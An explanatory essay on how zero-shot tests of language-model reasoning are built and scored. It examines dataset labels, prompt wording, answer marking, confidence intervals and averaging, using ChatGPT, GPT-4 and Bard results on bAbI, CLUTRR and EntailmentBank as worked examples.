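EntailmentBank contains 1,840 school science questions, each with a set of facts and a step-by-step explanation of the answer. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues built it to train programs to produce such explanations (*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, 2021). Three student annotators worked from each question and its correct answer, assembling facts that lead to the answer. The explanations average 3.2 steps, and half have only one or two.

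Bang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the facts and the question but not the explanation. In the example about a planet in the Milky Way, the answer follows from the facts, but a model could also answer "Earth" from general knowledge or because the facts contain no other plausible candidate. The second shortcut may work on many of the questions, because the annotators chose the facts with the answer in mind.

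EntailmentBank's questions come from ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), which introduced ARC, lists its sources, and most are US state school tests. Pupils who took these tests were given no supporting facts, and a model trained on a lot of science text may also be able to answer without them. In an appendix, Bang and colleagues wrote that they chose tasks whose solutions could be derived from the premises alone, without outside knowledge. Later in that appendix, they conceded that EntailmentBank might trigger ChatGPT's knowledge of the universe and help it answer correctly.

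They could have measured this effect by asking the same 30 questions without the facts. If ChatGPT had still answered about 25 correctly, its score of 28 would be weak evidence of deduction. If it had answered 10 correctly, most of the score would have come from using the facts, though not necessarily by deduction.

The steps in the explanations are also looser than the word "deductive" suggests. Dalvi and colleagues asked their annotators for conclusions that "a person would typically infer", which is a lower standard than requiring conclusions that must be true. In one of their examples, the premises are that an animal's shell is usually hard and that something hard can be used for protection, and the conclusion is that the shell is usually hard for protection. The premises don't prove that the shell is hard for that purpose, but the conclusion is a sensible explanation of why shells are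 hard, so the step is closer to abduction.

### Labels that change from paper to paper

The labels "deductive" and "inductive" for these datasets are less settled than they look in a table of results. Bang and colleagues use them inconsistently. The main text of their paper calls task 15 of bAbI inductive and task 16 deductive, but in all their tables, task 15 is deductive and task 16 is inductive. The scores in the text match the tables, so the error is a slip in the main text and the result stands. However, a reader who looks up the tasks by the numbers in the main text will mix them up.

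*A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same swap and extends it to the examples. It defines deduction as deriving necessary conclusions from known premises, but its example is a swan puzzle from bAbI task 16, in which Lily is a white swan and the solver has to infer that Greg, another swan, is white too. Its example of induction is a puzzle from task 15 about a sheep and the rule that sheep are afraid of wolves. It also lists EntailmentBank as a benchmark for induction. The slip by Bang and colleagues may have contributed to the bAbI error, but it can't explain the EntailmentBank error, because they consistently call EntailmentBank deductive.

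This survey's labels would reverse the conclusion drawn from ChatGPT-3.5's guided-prompt scores. The model's score would be 56 of 60 on inductive questions (task 15 and EntailmentBank) and 20 of 30 on deductive ones (task 16). Nobody should adopt these labels, since they contradict the survey's own definitions, but the example shows that a study's conclusion can depend on how it labels its questions, which most papers explain in only a sentence.

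Other papers' labels agree with those in Bang and colleagues' tables. López Espejel and colleagues used the same labels for all four datasets. *Quantifying the Capabilities of LLMs across Scale and Precision* (2024) reports a test of the Llama 2-Chat and Mistral model families on 30 questions from CLUTRR and task 16, and presents these datasets as a comprehensive measure of inductive reasoning. *Towards LogiGLUE* (2023), a survey with its own benchmark, lists CLUTRR as inductive and bAbI as both deductive and inductive, without giving task numbers. *PBEBench* (2025) reports zero-shot CLUTRR scores for newer models. It notes that the original work involved training, but still counts the dataset as a test of induction.

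This agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the papers are not independent. Bang and colleagues say they took their classification of the datasets from an earlier survey, and López Espejel and colleagues built directly on Bang and colleagues' work. CLUTRR's label comes from its makers, who were describing models that learned from training stories. The label seems to have stayed with the dataset after testers stopped supplying those stories.

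If CLUTRR counted as deduction, ChatGPT-3.5 would have 69 of 90 deductive questions right (77 per cent) and 20 of 30 inductive ones (67 per cent), compared with 93 and 55 per cent under the original classification. The only evidence on induction would then be 30 puzzles about the colours of animals, on which ChatGPT-3.5 scored zero when given the plain prompt.

### Evidence that could settle a label

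Researchers can check a test's label statistically as well as by reading the questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two criteria from measurement theory. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same ability rise and fall together across models. Discriminant validity means that these scores correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities. If zero-shot CLUTRR measures deduction, models that do well on it should also do well on other deductive tests, and this correlation should be stronger than the one with tests of induction.

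Bang and colleagues could not have applied either criterion to their main results, because both require correlating scores across many models and they had only one. The check is easier now that many models are available through APIs. The correlations still need careful interpretation, because better models tend to do better at everything, and two tests can correlate merely because both involve reading long stories. Bean and colleagues found that only 35 per cent of the benchmark papers they reviewed compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities.

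### Matching the two sets of questions

Even if the labels are correct, two scores can differ because of other differences between the questions, and the four datasets differ in several ways.

| Dataset | What a solver combines | Original answer format | Knowledge that can help or mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI task 15 | Two facts | One word | Which animals fear which |
| bAbI task 16 | Three facts | One word | Usual colours of animals |
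| CLUTRR | Two or more family relations | One relation from a fixed list | Family words and typical families |
| EntailmentBank | Facts, in 3.2 steps on average | One of four options | School science |

The two bAbI tasks are the better matched pair. Their items are similar in length and wording, and both have one-word answers. EntailmentBank and CLUTRR, the "advanced" pair, have little in common. A model that is good at school science but poor at tracking family relationships would do better on EntailmentBank, whatever its ability at deduction or induction.

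Answer format matters when choosing test questions. Sinha and colleagues had their models choose from a fixed list of relations, with no step-relations and no option to ask for more information, whereas ChatGPT could write anything, including such a request. EntailmentBank's questions lost their answer options too. *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (2023) explains that the dataset was not designed for answering questions, and restores the four options from ARC before using it that way. Near misses are more common without options. López Espejel and colleagues report that GPT-4 lost the mark on one question because it named only the Pacific Ocean when the reference answer was "oceans".

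Anyone who wants to compare deduction with induction would do better to write new questions in pairs than to collect old datasets. A deductive item can state that swans are yellow where its inductive partner lists four yellow swans, and both can then ask for the colour of a fifth. (Such a pair still doesn't show whether a model fails to find the rule or fails to apply it, which takes a separate experiment.) Before testing, it is worth checking the following:

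- Both sets have about the same number of sentences. Irrelevant ones can make up the difference.
- The solver has to combine the same number of facts, or the comparison is between questions with equal counts.
- The answer format is the same in both sets. If "cannot be determined" is an option, it is a defensible answer to every inductive question, so both sets should ask for the most likely answer or leave the option out.
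- General knowledge doesn't give the answer away. The tester should ask each question once without the facts, and ask separately about any rule that the question takes for granted.
- No situation fits the premises of a deductive question and makes its reference answer false. An inductive question has several observed cases, and nothing like the two lions of different colours.
- Two people who don't know where a question came from sort it into the same category.

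## Wording the prompt in a zero-shot test

Even with well-matched questions, a model's score can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On 30 bAbI puzzles about the colours of animals, ChatGPT-3.5 got 0 right with a plain prompt and 20 with a guided one. Bang and colleagues concluded that explicitly asking for a reasonable inference improves the model's reasoning. But their two prompts also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning.

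### The guided prompt

In the plain prompt, each fact had its own numbered line and the question came last. For the guided prompt, Bang and colleagues put the facts into a paragraph and told ChatGPT to "do a reasonable inference on this question using inductive reasoning". For the deductive puzzles, they changed "inductive" to "deductive".

The instruction names the kind of reasoning and makes clear that the model should go beyond the stated facts and that a reasonable conclusion is enough. This wording should help more with induction than with deduction, because an inductive puzzle requires a best guess and the word "reasonable" allows the model to make one.

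The guided prompt they print for the colour puzzles also includes the sentence "The most recent fact is the correct fact." They don't explain it, but it may be there for puzzles in which animals of the same species differ in colour. López Espejel and colleagues, who used the same instruction without this sentence, had one such puzzle. Two swans are white, a third, listed last, is yellow, and the reference answer for a fourth is "yellow". All three models they tested answered "white", which is the better inductive guess but was marked wrong. The extra sentence would have supported the answer "yellow".

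The sentence can also reveal the answer. In the puzzle about Bernhard the swan, the last fact is that Brian is yellow, so a model could find the right answer by copying the last colour. In other puzzles, this would give the wrong answer. One used by López Espejel and colleagues ends with a yellow swan but asks for the colour of a lion, and the reference answer is "gray".

Nobody reported testing the same puzzles with and without the extra sentence, so how much it contributed to the score of 20 is unknown. The sentence can't explain the whole improvement, because López Espejel and colleagues also found a large one without it. The numbered lines are probably not the main cause of the low plain score, because the plain puzzle they print is an ordinary paragraph and their plain score was still only 1 out of 30.

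### Plain and guided scores

The two teams tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, with both kinds of prompt. In the table, "Hong Kong" means Bang and colleagues, and "Novelis" means López Espejel and colleagues. All scores are out of 30 and date from 2023. Deduction here means bAbI task 15, and induction means task 16.

| Team | Model | Deduction, plain | Deduction, guided | Induction, plain | Induction, guided |
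|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | ChatGPT-3.5 | 19 | 28 | 0 | 20 |
| Hong Kong | GPT-4 | 17 | 26 | 0 | 25 |
| Novelis | ChatGPT-3.5 | 28 | 26 | 1 | 14 |
| Novelis | GPT-4 | 27 | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Novelis | Bard | 25 | 25 | 15 | 20 |

Every model did better on deduction than on induction with both prompts, but the gap depended on the wording. With the plain prompt, it ranged from 10 questions for Bard to 27 for ChatGPT-3.5 in the Novelis test. With the guided prompt, it shrank in every case, and for GPT-4 it fell to one question in one test and two in the other. GPT-4's plain-prompt scores alone would have suggested that it could hardly do induction at all.

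The guided prompt did not reliably help with deduction. It added nine correct answers for both models in the Hong Kong tests, but in the Novelis tests one score fell by two, one rose by three and one stayed the same. López Espejel and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT-3.5 might have been trained on more questions without such instructions, and so learned to answer them in that form, but a difference of two questions is small enough to be due to chance.

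Asking for a "reasonable" inference may cause errors in a deductive puzzle, where the conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises. In one guided puzzle, Emily is a sheep and sheep are afraid of mice. Bard inferred that Emily was afraid of mice, then added that she was also afraid of wolves, reasoning that both were predators that could harm her. The paper doesn't include Bard's reply to the same puzzle with a plain prompt, so Bard might have made this mistake anyway.

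The wording can also affect what ChatGPT bases an answer on. Given a plain prompt, ChatGPT-3.5 called Lily the frog green because frogs typically are. When López Espejel and colleagues used the guided prompt, which instructs the model to base its inference on the given facts, ChatGPT-3.5 gave the same answer but reasoned from the frogs in the puzzle. It wrongly counted Lily among the frogs whose colour was given. Both replies match the reference answer, but ChatGPT-3.5 only attempted the kind of inference the puzzle is meant to test when it was given the guided prompt.

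### Inability or unwillingness to guess

When asked the plain question about Bernhard, ChatGPT-3.5 replied that "it is not specified in the given information what color Bernhard is". Bang and colleagues marked this wrong and report that most of its replies to the plain inductive puzzles took this form.

The reply is literally true. The plain prompt doesn't make clear whether "What color is Bernhard?" asks for what the facts establish or for the best guess. When the guided prompt made this clear, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that Bernhard was yellow because Brian was, which shows it could find and use the relevant case.

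There is still a good argument for marking the reply wrong. Bang and colleagues regarded the bAbI puzzles as prerequisites, meaning that if ChatGPT fails on them, it will probably also fail on real tasks that need similar reasoning. Chatbot users usually want the likely answer, and they don't name a form of inference when they ask for it. Someone who describes a printer fault, for example, wants to hear the probable cause, and "the cause is not specified" would be useless to them. The plain score fairly measures how often the model offers a likely conclusion without being asked for one.

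But guessing has risks too. López Espejel and colleagues remark that a wrong answer can be more hazardous than an admission that the model can't tell. Which is worse depends on how the model is used, and a puzzle about swans doesn't show how harmful a mistake would be.

A score of 0 out of 30 is weak evidence that ChatGPT-3.5 was unable to generalise from cases. In the replies that López Espejel and colleagues print for the guided prompt, it gave the expected colour 14 times. In at least 13 of its 16 misses, it declined to name a colour. In another it offered two colours, and in the puzzle with the white and yellow swans it chose the more common one. So when it named a single colour, it was nearly always right, whereas random guessing among the puzzles' four colours (white, yellow, green and grey) would have been right about a quarter of the time.

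In some of these refusals, the model had found the relevant case. In one puzzle, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that Lily was a grey lion and that Bernhard was also a lion, but that it couldn't infer his colour. In others, the model seems to have missed the relevant case. Asked about Greg the swan, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that there was no information about the colour of swans, although the puzzle includes a grey swan. Both kinds of refusal score zero, and a tester can only tell them apart by reading the explanations.

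The refusals don't seem to come from weighing the evidence carefully either. ChatGPT-3.5 declined to guess the colour of a lion when the three other lions in the puzzle were all grey, yet it inferred that a frog was yellow from a single yellow frog. A cautious reasoner would have been more willing to guess the lion's colour, since three examples are better evidence than one.

GPT-4's guided replies, which scored 28, often began with a caution that the facts didn't determine the colour and then gave an "educated guess". This is probably the most useful kind of reply, because it gives the likely answer and shows how firmly the facts support it.

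### What a zero-shot prompt can contain

Apart from solved examples, a tester can add almost anything to a zero-shot prompt, and each addition changes what the test measures.

The simplest addition to a prompt is a description of the task. For abduction, López Espejel and colleagues asked the models to determine which of two hypotheses better explained the observations. This makes clear what counts as an answer, so a failure is more likely to come from poor reasoning. A list of permitted answers restricts the response further. Bang and colleagues gave ChatGPT eight directions to choose from in the simpler StepGame questions, with no option for "not specified". Their colour puzzles had no such list, so ChatGPT could more easily decline to answer.

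Naming the kind of reasoning in the prompt makes the test narrower, because the model no longer has to recognise which kind the question calls for, which is part of the difficulty outside a test. The prompt can also name the wrong kind. López Espejel and colleagues asked the models to answer the CLUTRR family questions "through inductive reasoning". In one story, Jeffrey's brother William is Gabrielle's grandson. ChatGPT-3.5 replied that induction means drawing general conclusions from specific observations, and that the story contained no evidence for such a conclusion. The expected answer, that Jeffrey is Gabrielle's grandson, comes from applying a rule about families, so the label pointed the model to the wrong method. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 2 out of 30 on CLUTRR with this prompt. Without a run on the same stories that leaves out the label, we can't tell how many of the 28 misses it caused.

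For mathematics, López Espejel and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. This tests whether the model can solve a problem when it writes out its working. The working doesn't always lead to the right conclusion. In one problem, ChatGPT-3.5 correctly found that b was 0 and i was 4, then concluded that b was not smaller than i, and in the next sentence said that it was smaller.

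They did the opposite on EntailmentBank, one of their two deductive datasets, and told the models to answer in a few words without explanation. This makes replies easier to mark, but it discourages a model from working through several facts before it answers. On the bAbI puzzles, the same models could write whole paragraphs. Comparing these categories therefore partly means comparing answers given with and without a chain of thought.

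Bang and colleagues also worded their prompts inconsistently across categories. They tried plain and guided prompts on the bAbI puzzles and used the guided scores to compare ChatGPT with earlier models, but the CLUTRR and EntailmentBank prompts they print contain no added instruction. ChatGPT's score of 13 out of 30 on CLUTRR may therefore reflect refusals that a request for the most likely relation would have prevented.

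### Prompt wording and newer models

Newer models are still sensitive to wording, which matters most when the tester is comparing models with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares 15 models using prompts that range from generic to specific. More specific prompts raised the average scores. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14 per cent of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones whatever the prompt, but in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, some models moved by as many as seven places.

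In the 2023 colour puzzles, the prompt mattered more than the model. GPT-4 gave 25 or 26 more correct answers with the guided prompt than with the plain one, depending on the team. Replacing ChatGPT-3.5 with GPT-4 added at most one correct answer with the plain prompt and 5 or 14 with the guided prompt. This is probably because the guided prompt changed the task from reporting what the facts show to making a guess.

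Changes to a prompt that don't alter its meaning can also affect the results. *Brittlebench* (2026) tests the effect of typing errors, extra spaces, quotation marks and line breaks. A single such change altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 63 per cent of cases. Rankings were generally more stable when the prompt included solved examples, so zero-shot tests are more sensitive to these changes. In the paper by López Espejel and colleagues, the CLUTRR prompts in the appendix contain two misspellings, "throught" and "asnwer", that are absent from the template in the main text. The misspellings may not have affected the results, but anyone repeating the test would need to know which version the models received.

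Choosing a prompt after seeing the scores is a greater danger. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reports a test of six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. By choosing from about 40 prompts for each task, a tester could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the standard prompt. These models are not chatbots, and the result may be less extreme for large models. But a tester could widen or close a gap between deduction and induction in the same way, by picking a favourable wording for one and an unfavourable wording for the other.

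### A procedure for choosing prompts

It is safest to write the prompts before the test and try them only on questions that won't be in it. Testers should use several wordings, each with every category of question. "Using only these facts, give the most likely answer" suits both deduction and induction, because the most likely answer is the necessary conclusion in deduction and the best guess in induction. To find out whether naming the kind of reasoning helps, testers can run the same questions with and without the name.

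Both categories should also include some questions for which "cannot be determined" is the right answer, because a model that always guesses will fail them. A colour puzzle could ask about a lion when the facts mention no other lion, and a deductive puzzle could leave out the rule about what sheep fear. The prompt can then tell the model to reply "cannot be determined" only if the facts give no reason to prefer any answer. Under that instruction, one yellow swan is a reason to answer "yellow", so a model that declines to answer is wrong there, and one that always declines will fail every question that has an answer.

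The test report should print every prompt in full, give the score for each wording, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) offers two ways to summarise the variation. One is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across prompts, which is small if the wording makes little difference. The other, for tests of several models, ranks the models under each prompt and averages the agreement between rankings over every pair of prompts. To compare deduction with induction, the tester also needs the difference between their scores under each wording.

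Thirty questions per category are too few to safely name one wording as the best, because a prompt that wins by two questions may lose on the next 30. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that scores are sensitive to noise when data are limited, and points out that this can also change the order of the prompts.

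## Marking the answers and comparing the scores

It is often easy to tell whether a chatbot's reply agrees with the reference answer. In the puzzle about Winona the sheep, the reference answer is "mouse", and Bang and colleagues marked ChatGPT-3.5 correct for replying that Winona was afraid of mice. But some replies are open to dispute, and in a set of 30 questions, marking one of them right instead of wrong raises the score by more than three percentage points.

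### Marking by hand

On CLUTRR, ChatGPT answered that Alma was Gabrielle's stepdaughter, where the reference answer was "daughter". Bang and colleagues classed this reply as a hallucination. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which the text can neither confirm nor refute. Their table of examples lists "stepdaughter" as intrinsic, but their discussion calls it extrinsic. The discussion is right, because nothing in the printed story rules out a stepdaughter, and the reply is wrong only in that it differs from the reference answer.

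In the test by López Espejel and colleagues, the mark GPT-4 lost for answering "The Pacific Ocean" is also open to dispute. The question asked for the greatest source of wild fish for people, and the reference answer was "oceans". The supplied facts were that the ocean is the largest body of water, that bodies of water are a source of wild fish, and that larger ones hold more fish. A strict marker could reject GPT-4's answer because the Pacific isn't in the supplied facts, while a lenient one could accept it because the Pacific is the largest single ocean and would therefore hold the most fish.

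Some replies give the reference answer among others. When asked what a scientist should study to learn about ancient environments, GPT-4 named palaeoclimate data, fossil records and sedimentary layers. The reference answer was "fossil records". Bang and colleagues accepted replies to the letter-string analogies if they matched or contained the reference answer. That rule is harmless when a reply gives one answer, but it rewards a model for listing several. Other replies are unrelated to the question. When López Espejel and colleagues asked Bard about the phases of the moon, it replied that it couldn't create images yet. That reply earns no marks, but it doesn't show that Bard failed at deduction.

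The reference answer can be doubtful. One of the abductive questions says that Ryan climbed a long set of stairs to a water slide and that it was even more fun than he expected. The model must choose whether he was scared to go down the slide or loved it. The reference answer is that he was scared, presumably because this explains his low expectations. ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard all chose the other explanation, and López Espejel and colleagues concede that the question can be hard even for a human. When several models give the same "wrong" answer, the tester should check the reference answer before marking the models wrong.

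Bang and colleagues also applied different rules to different datasets. For the Pep-3k questions about plausible events, they checked whether ChatGPT gave relevant reasons as well as the right verdict. For the E-CARE questions about causes and effects, they looked mainly at the verdict. They treated refusals differently in the colour puzzles and the COVID-19 claims. Each rule is reasonable for its dataset, but the percentages don't all measure the same thing.

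It helps to write the marking rules before reading any replies, and to have two people mark independently without knowing which category or model a reply belongs to. They should then report how often they agreed, because even experts with written instructions disagree a good deal. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers assess each of 46 papers in their survey, and the average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

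### Automatic marking with human checks

A small team can read 600 replies but not hundreds of thousands. Laskar, Bari and colleagues (2023) combined scripts with human markers to analyse 255,000 replies on 140 datasets in *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets*.

Before OpenAI opened the API, a team member typed each prompt into the web page, and at least two people compared the reply with the reference answer. If they disagreed, a third person joined and the majority decided. The API let the team collect replies automatically. They still marked many datasets by hand, but for the large ones they wrote a script that used exact or approximate word matching to look for an answer in each reply and compared it with the reference answer. People read the replies that the script couldn't interpret. For summaries and translations, the team used only automatic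 scores.

They also published the scores that the scripts gave without human help. Some of the differences were large:

| Dataset | Expected answer | Script alone | Script and human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | A few words | 39.6% | 50.5% |
| NQ-Open | A few words | 41.5% | 48.1% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | A phrase from a passage, or none | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| PIQA | One of two options | 68.7% | 62.1% |
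| ARC, hard questions | One of several options | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| ANLI, first round | One of three labels | 62.3% | 62.3% |

Scripts were least reliable at marking free answers, where a correct reply can take many forms. On WebQuestions, human checks changed the score by the equivalent of about 220 of the 2,032 questions, or about 11 percentage points. With that many questions in the test, chance in which ones were selected would typically shift the score by only about two points. Adding questions therefore doesn't fix marking errors, and a large test marked by a poor script can be less accurate than a small one marked carefully by people.

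PIQA was the only test on which the human checks lowered the score. The script must have given credit for some replies that people then rejected, because counting unreadable replies as wrong could only have made its score too low. People read the replies that the script couldn't interpret, but they may never see those it interpreted wrongly. A tester can catch such errors by also checking a random sample of the replies that the script did mark. Bean and colleagues recommend validating any automatic extraction of answers, including extraction by another language model. Under exact matching, for example, "mice" would not count as "mouse". Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 81 per cent used exact matching at least in part, and 41 per cent used nothing else.

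Laskar and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer questions from some datasets "without any explanation" so that the scripts could read its replies more easily. This has the same drawback as asking for a few words on EntailmentBank, and it also removes the explanation that could show how the model reached its answer. In tasks that gave mathematical symbols new meanings, the team found correct answers with faulty reasoning and wrong answers with correct reasoning. Ideally, a test of reasoning should mark the answer and the explanation separately.

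Human markers can also find mistakes in the dataset. Reference answers to factual questions can become outdated, unlike answers to questions about imaginary sheep and swans. EfficientQA, a set of factual questions, includes one about who has the most Instagram followers in India. ChatGPT named the cricketer Virat Kohli, but the reference answer was still the actress Priyanka Chopra, who had lost first place. Correcting such outdated answers raised ChatGPT's score from 68 to 71.1 per cent.

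### What 30 questions can show

Even if every reply is marked correctly, the score depends on which 30 questions the tester happened to draw. A confidence interval gives a range for the true accuracy, which is the share of all questions of that type that the model would answer correctly. If testers repeatedly drew new samples and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

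The interval in most textbooks is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few questions and a score near 0 or 100 per cent, it can give impossible results. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

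Here z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 28 correct out of 30, p is 0.933, the first two terms add up to 0.997, the part after ± is 0.110, and the divisor is 1.128. The interval therefore runs from 0.887/1.128 to 1.107/1.128, or from 79 to 98 per cent. The same calculation for some of ChatGPT-3.5's other scores gives:

| Questions | Correct | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
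| bAbI task 15, guided (deduction) | 28/30 | 84–102% | 79–98% |
| bAbI task 16, guided (induction) | 20/30 | 50–84% | 49–81% |
| CLUTRR (induction) | 13/30 | 26–61% | 27–61% |
| bAbI task 16, plain (induction) | 0/30 | 0–0% | 0–11% |
| Letter-string analogies | 30/30 | 100–100% | 89–100% |

EntailmentBank has the same score and interval as the first row. For both, the textbook method gives an upper limit of 102 per cent accuracy. Its interval for letter-string analogies, based on only 30 questions, implies that ChatGPT would never miss one. The Wilson intervals are more sensible but wide. On CLUTRR, ChatGPT's true accuracy could be anywhere from just over a quarter to three fifths.

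Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for small tests, measured how often different intervals contain the true accuracy. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95 per cent interval contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time, and it did worse in smaller tests. The Wilson interval performed well at every size, as did a simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 28 out of 30, the Bayesian interval is also 79 to 98 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no number of questions above which the textbook method becomes safe, and argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large tests.

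A comparison between two scores needs its own calculation. Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if ChatGPT were equally good at both sets of questions. For 28 out of 30 against 20 out of 30, this probability, the p-value, is about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. (The Wilson intervals for these two scores overlap slightly, which shows that overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference.)

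Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is conservative, especially in small samples, and recommend a Bayesian interval for the difference. For the two bAbI scores, the interval runs from about 6 to 44 percentage points. This is more informative than the p-value because it shows how uncertain the size of the gap is. ChatGPT was very probably better at the deductive puzzles, but the difference could be small or very large.

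The result also depends on a few marks. If a more lenient marker had accepted two more of the inductive replies, the scores would have been 28 and 22, and the p-value would have risen to 0.08. Two sets of 30 questions can reveal only large differences. If one score is 28, the other must be 21 or lower for the difference to be significant on Fisher's test. A tester needs roughly 300 questions in each set to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 80 and 70 per cent accuracy.

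When both sides of a comparison use the same questions, a paired test is better. It uses only the questions on which the two results differ. On the deductive bAbI puzzles, GPT-4 got 27 of 30 right with the plain prompt and all 30 with the guided one, which López Espejel and colleagues called "significantly" better. Three answers changed, all from wrong to right. If the prompt made no difference, three changes would all go in the same direction one time in four, so the p-value is 0.25. López Espejel and colleagues also described a difference between 25 and 27 on EntailmentBank as not statistically significant, which is correct, but they reported no test for either claim.

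Only 16 per cent of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, rightly cautions that the lack of such analysis doesn't make every reported difference noise. For example, Bang and colleagues published the gap between deduction and induction without error bars, but it passes a statistical test.

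### From question sets to kinds of reasoning

With the two datasets of each kind combined, ChatGPT-3.5 answered 56 of 60 deductive questions correctly and 33 of 60 inductive ones. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about two in a million, so chance in the choice of questions can't reasonably explain the gap.

The test only compares two sets of questions and doesn't account for other differences between them. Most of the strength of the combined result comes from EntailmentBank and CLUTRR, which on their own give a p-value of about 0.00005. They are also less well matched than the bAbI puzzles, which give a p-value of 0.02.

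The spatial questions show how misleading a small p-value can be here. ChatGPT got 17 out of 20 right with words such as "under" but only 5 out of 20 with clock positions. The p-value for this difference is about 0.0003, far smaller than for the two sets of bAbI puzzles. Yet both sets of spatial questions require reversing a single spatial relation, so the difference came from the wording alone, or at least from something other than the kind of reasoning.

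Pooling also assumes that the questions are independent draws from one source. Bowyer and colleagues argue that results from different sub-tasks can't meet this assumption, and that each sub-task needs its own analysis. Even within one dataset, 30 closely related questions can carry less information than 30 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of several questions about the same passage. The bAbI puzzles probably have a similar problem, since a program generated them all from the same few animals, names and sentence patterns.

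For a claim about induction in general, the sample is only four datasets, two deductive and two inductive. If the labels were assigned at random, there would be six equally likely ways to choose the two deductive datasets, and one of them would pick the two with the highest scores. The observed order would therefore arise by chance one time in six. More questions from the same four datasets would narrow the intervals but wouldn't change this probability.

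### How the average of 63.41 per cent came about

Bang and colleagues report that ChatGPT was 63.41 per cent accurate "on average in 10 different reasoning categories". This figure is a pooled average, the total number of correct answers divided by the total number of samples, although the wording suggests an average of ten category scores. The rows of their table add up to 402 correct answers out of 634, which is 63.41 per cent, and 634 is also the number of samples they state.

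The sum gives the reported average only if it includes both the plain and the guided results for the bAbI puzzles, so those 60 puzzles count twice. It also requires the mathematics score of 13 out of 30 from the table. With the 7 out of 30 in the text, the average would be 62.5 per cent. The average was therefore calculated with the table's score, but this doesn't show which score is correct.

Pooling gives spatial reasoning the most weight because it accounts for 184 of the 634 questions, or 29 per cent. Analogy, causation and every other category with a single dataset account for less than 5 per cent each. The team asked 60 of the spatial questions to find out why ChatGPT was struggling with directions. Asking them was good practice, but including them in the average gave one of ChatGPT's weakest categories even more influence.

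Other ways of averaging the same published scores give quite different results:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| All rows pooled, plain and guided | 63.4% |
| All rows pooled, plain bAbI results only | 61.7% |
| All rows pooled, guided bAbI results only | 66.7% |
| Ten categories weighted equally, plain bAbI results only | 66.0% |
| Ten categories weighted equally, guided bAbI results only | 70.8% |

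The equal-weight average of about 71 per cent is closer to what "on average in 10 categories" suggests, but it depends on how the team divided reasoning into categories. It also gives each of the 30 analogy questions about six times the weight of a spatial question, so a few lucky answers in a small category matter more. With the same marks, the choice of method moves the result by up to nine points, which is a good reason to report the categories separately. If a paper does give an average, it should state the formula and the weights.

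### Uneven baselines

Other models' scores help us judge ChatGPT's only if they come from the same test. The other models in Bang and colleagues' main table were tested on the full test sets, so nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from ChatGPT's scores. For example, ChatGPT's 43 per cent on CLUTRR may not be a real improvement on the best earlier zero-shot score of 28.6 per cent, because the confidence interval for 13 correct answers out of 30 starts at 27 per cent.

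On EntailmentBank, the models also answered different questions. The table lists ChatGPT's 93.3 per cent beside 86.5 for a fine-tuned model and 78.6 for an earlier zero-shot model, and cites the paper that introduced ARC as the source for that row. EntailmentBank's questions come from ARC, but the original versions have answer options and no selected facts, whereas ChatGPT was given the facts and no options. Even if the tests had been the same, ChatGPT's interval of 79 to 98 per cent would include the fine-tuned model's score.

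Laskar and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they tested ChatGPT on ARC itself. It correctly answered 94.0 per cent of 2,376 easy questions and 84.6 per cent of 1,172 hard ones, or about 91 per cent overall, which is nearly the same as its 28 out of 30 on EntailmentBank. The multiple-choice options will have helped, and the team used a later version of the model, but the result suggests that ChatGPT could answer most such questions from general knowledge. Its EntailmentBank score is therefore weak evidence that it deduced the answers from the supplied facts.

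For Pep-3k, the table compares two different measures. It lists the results as AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen plausible event above a randomly chosen implausible one. The fine-tuned model's 67.0 is AUC, but ChatGPT's 93.3 is accuracy, based on 28 correct verdicts out of 30.

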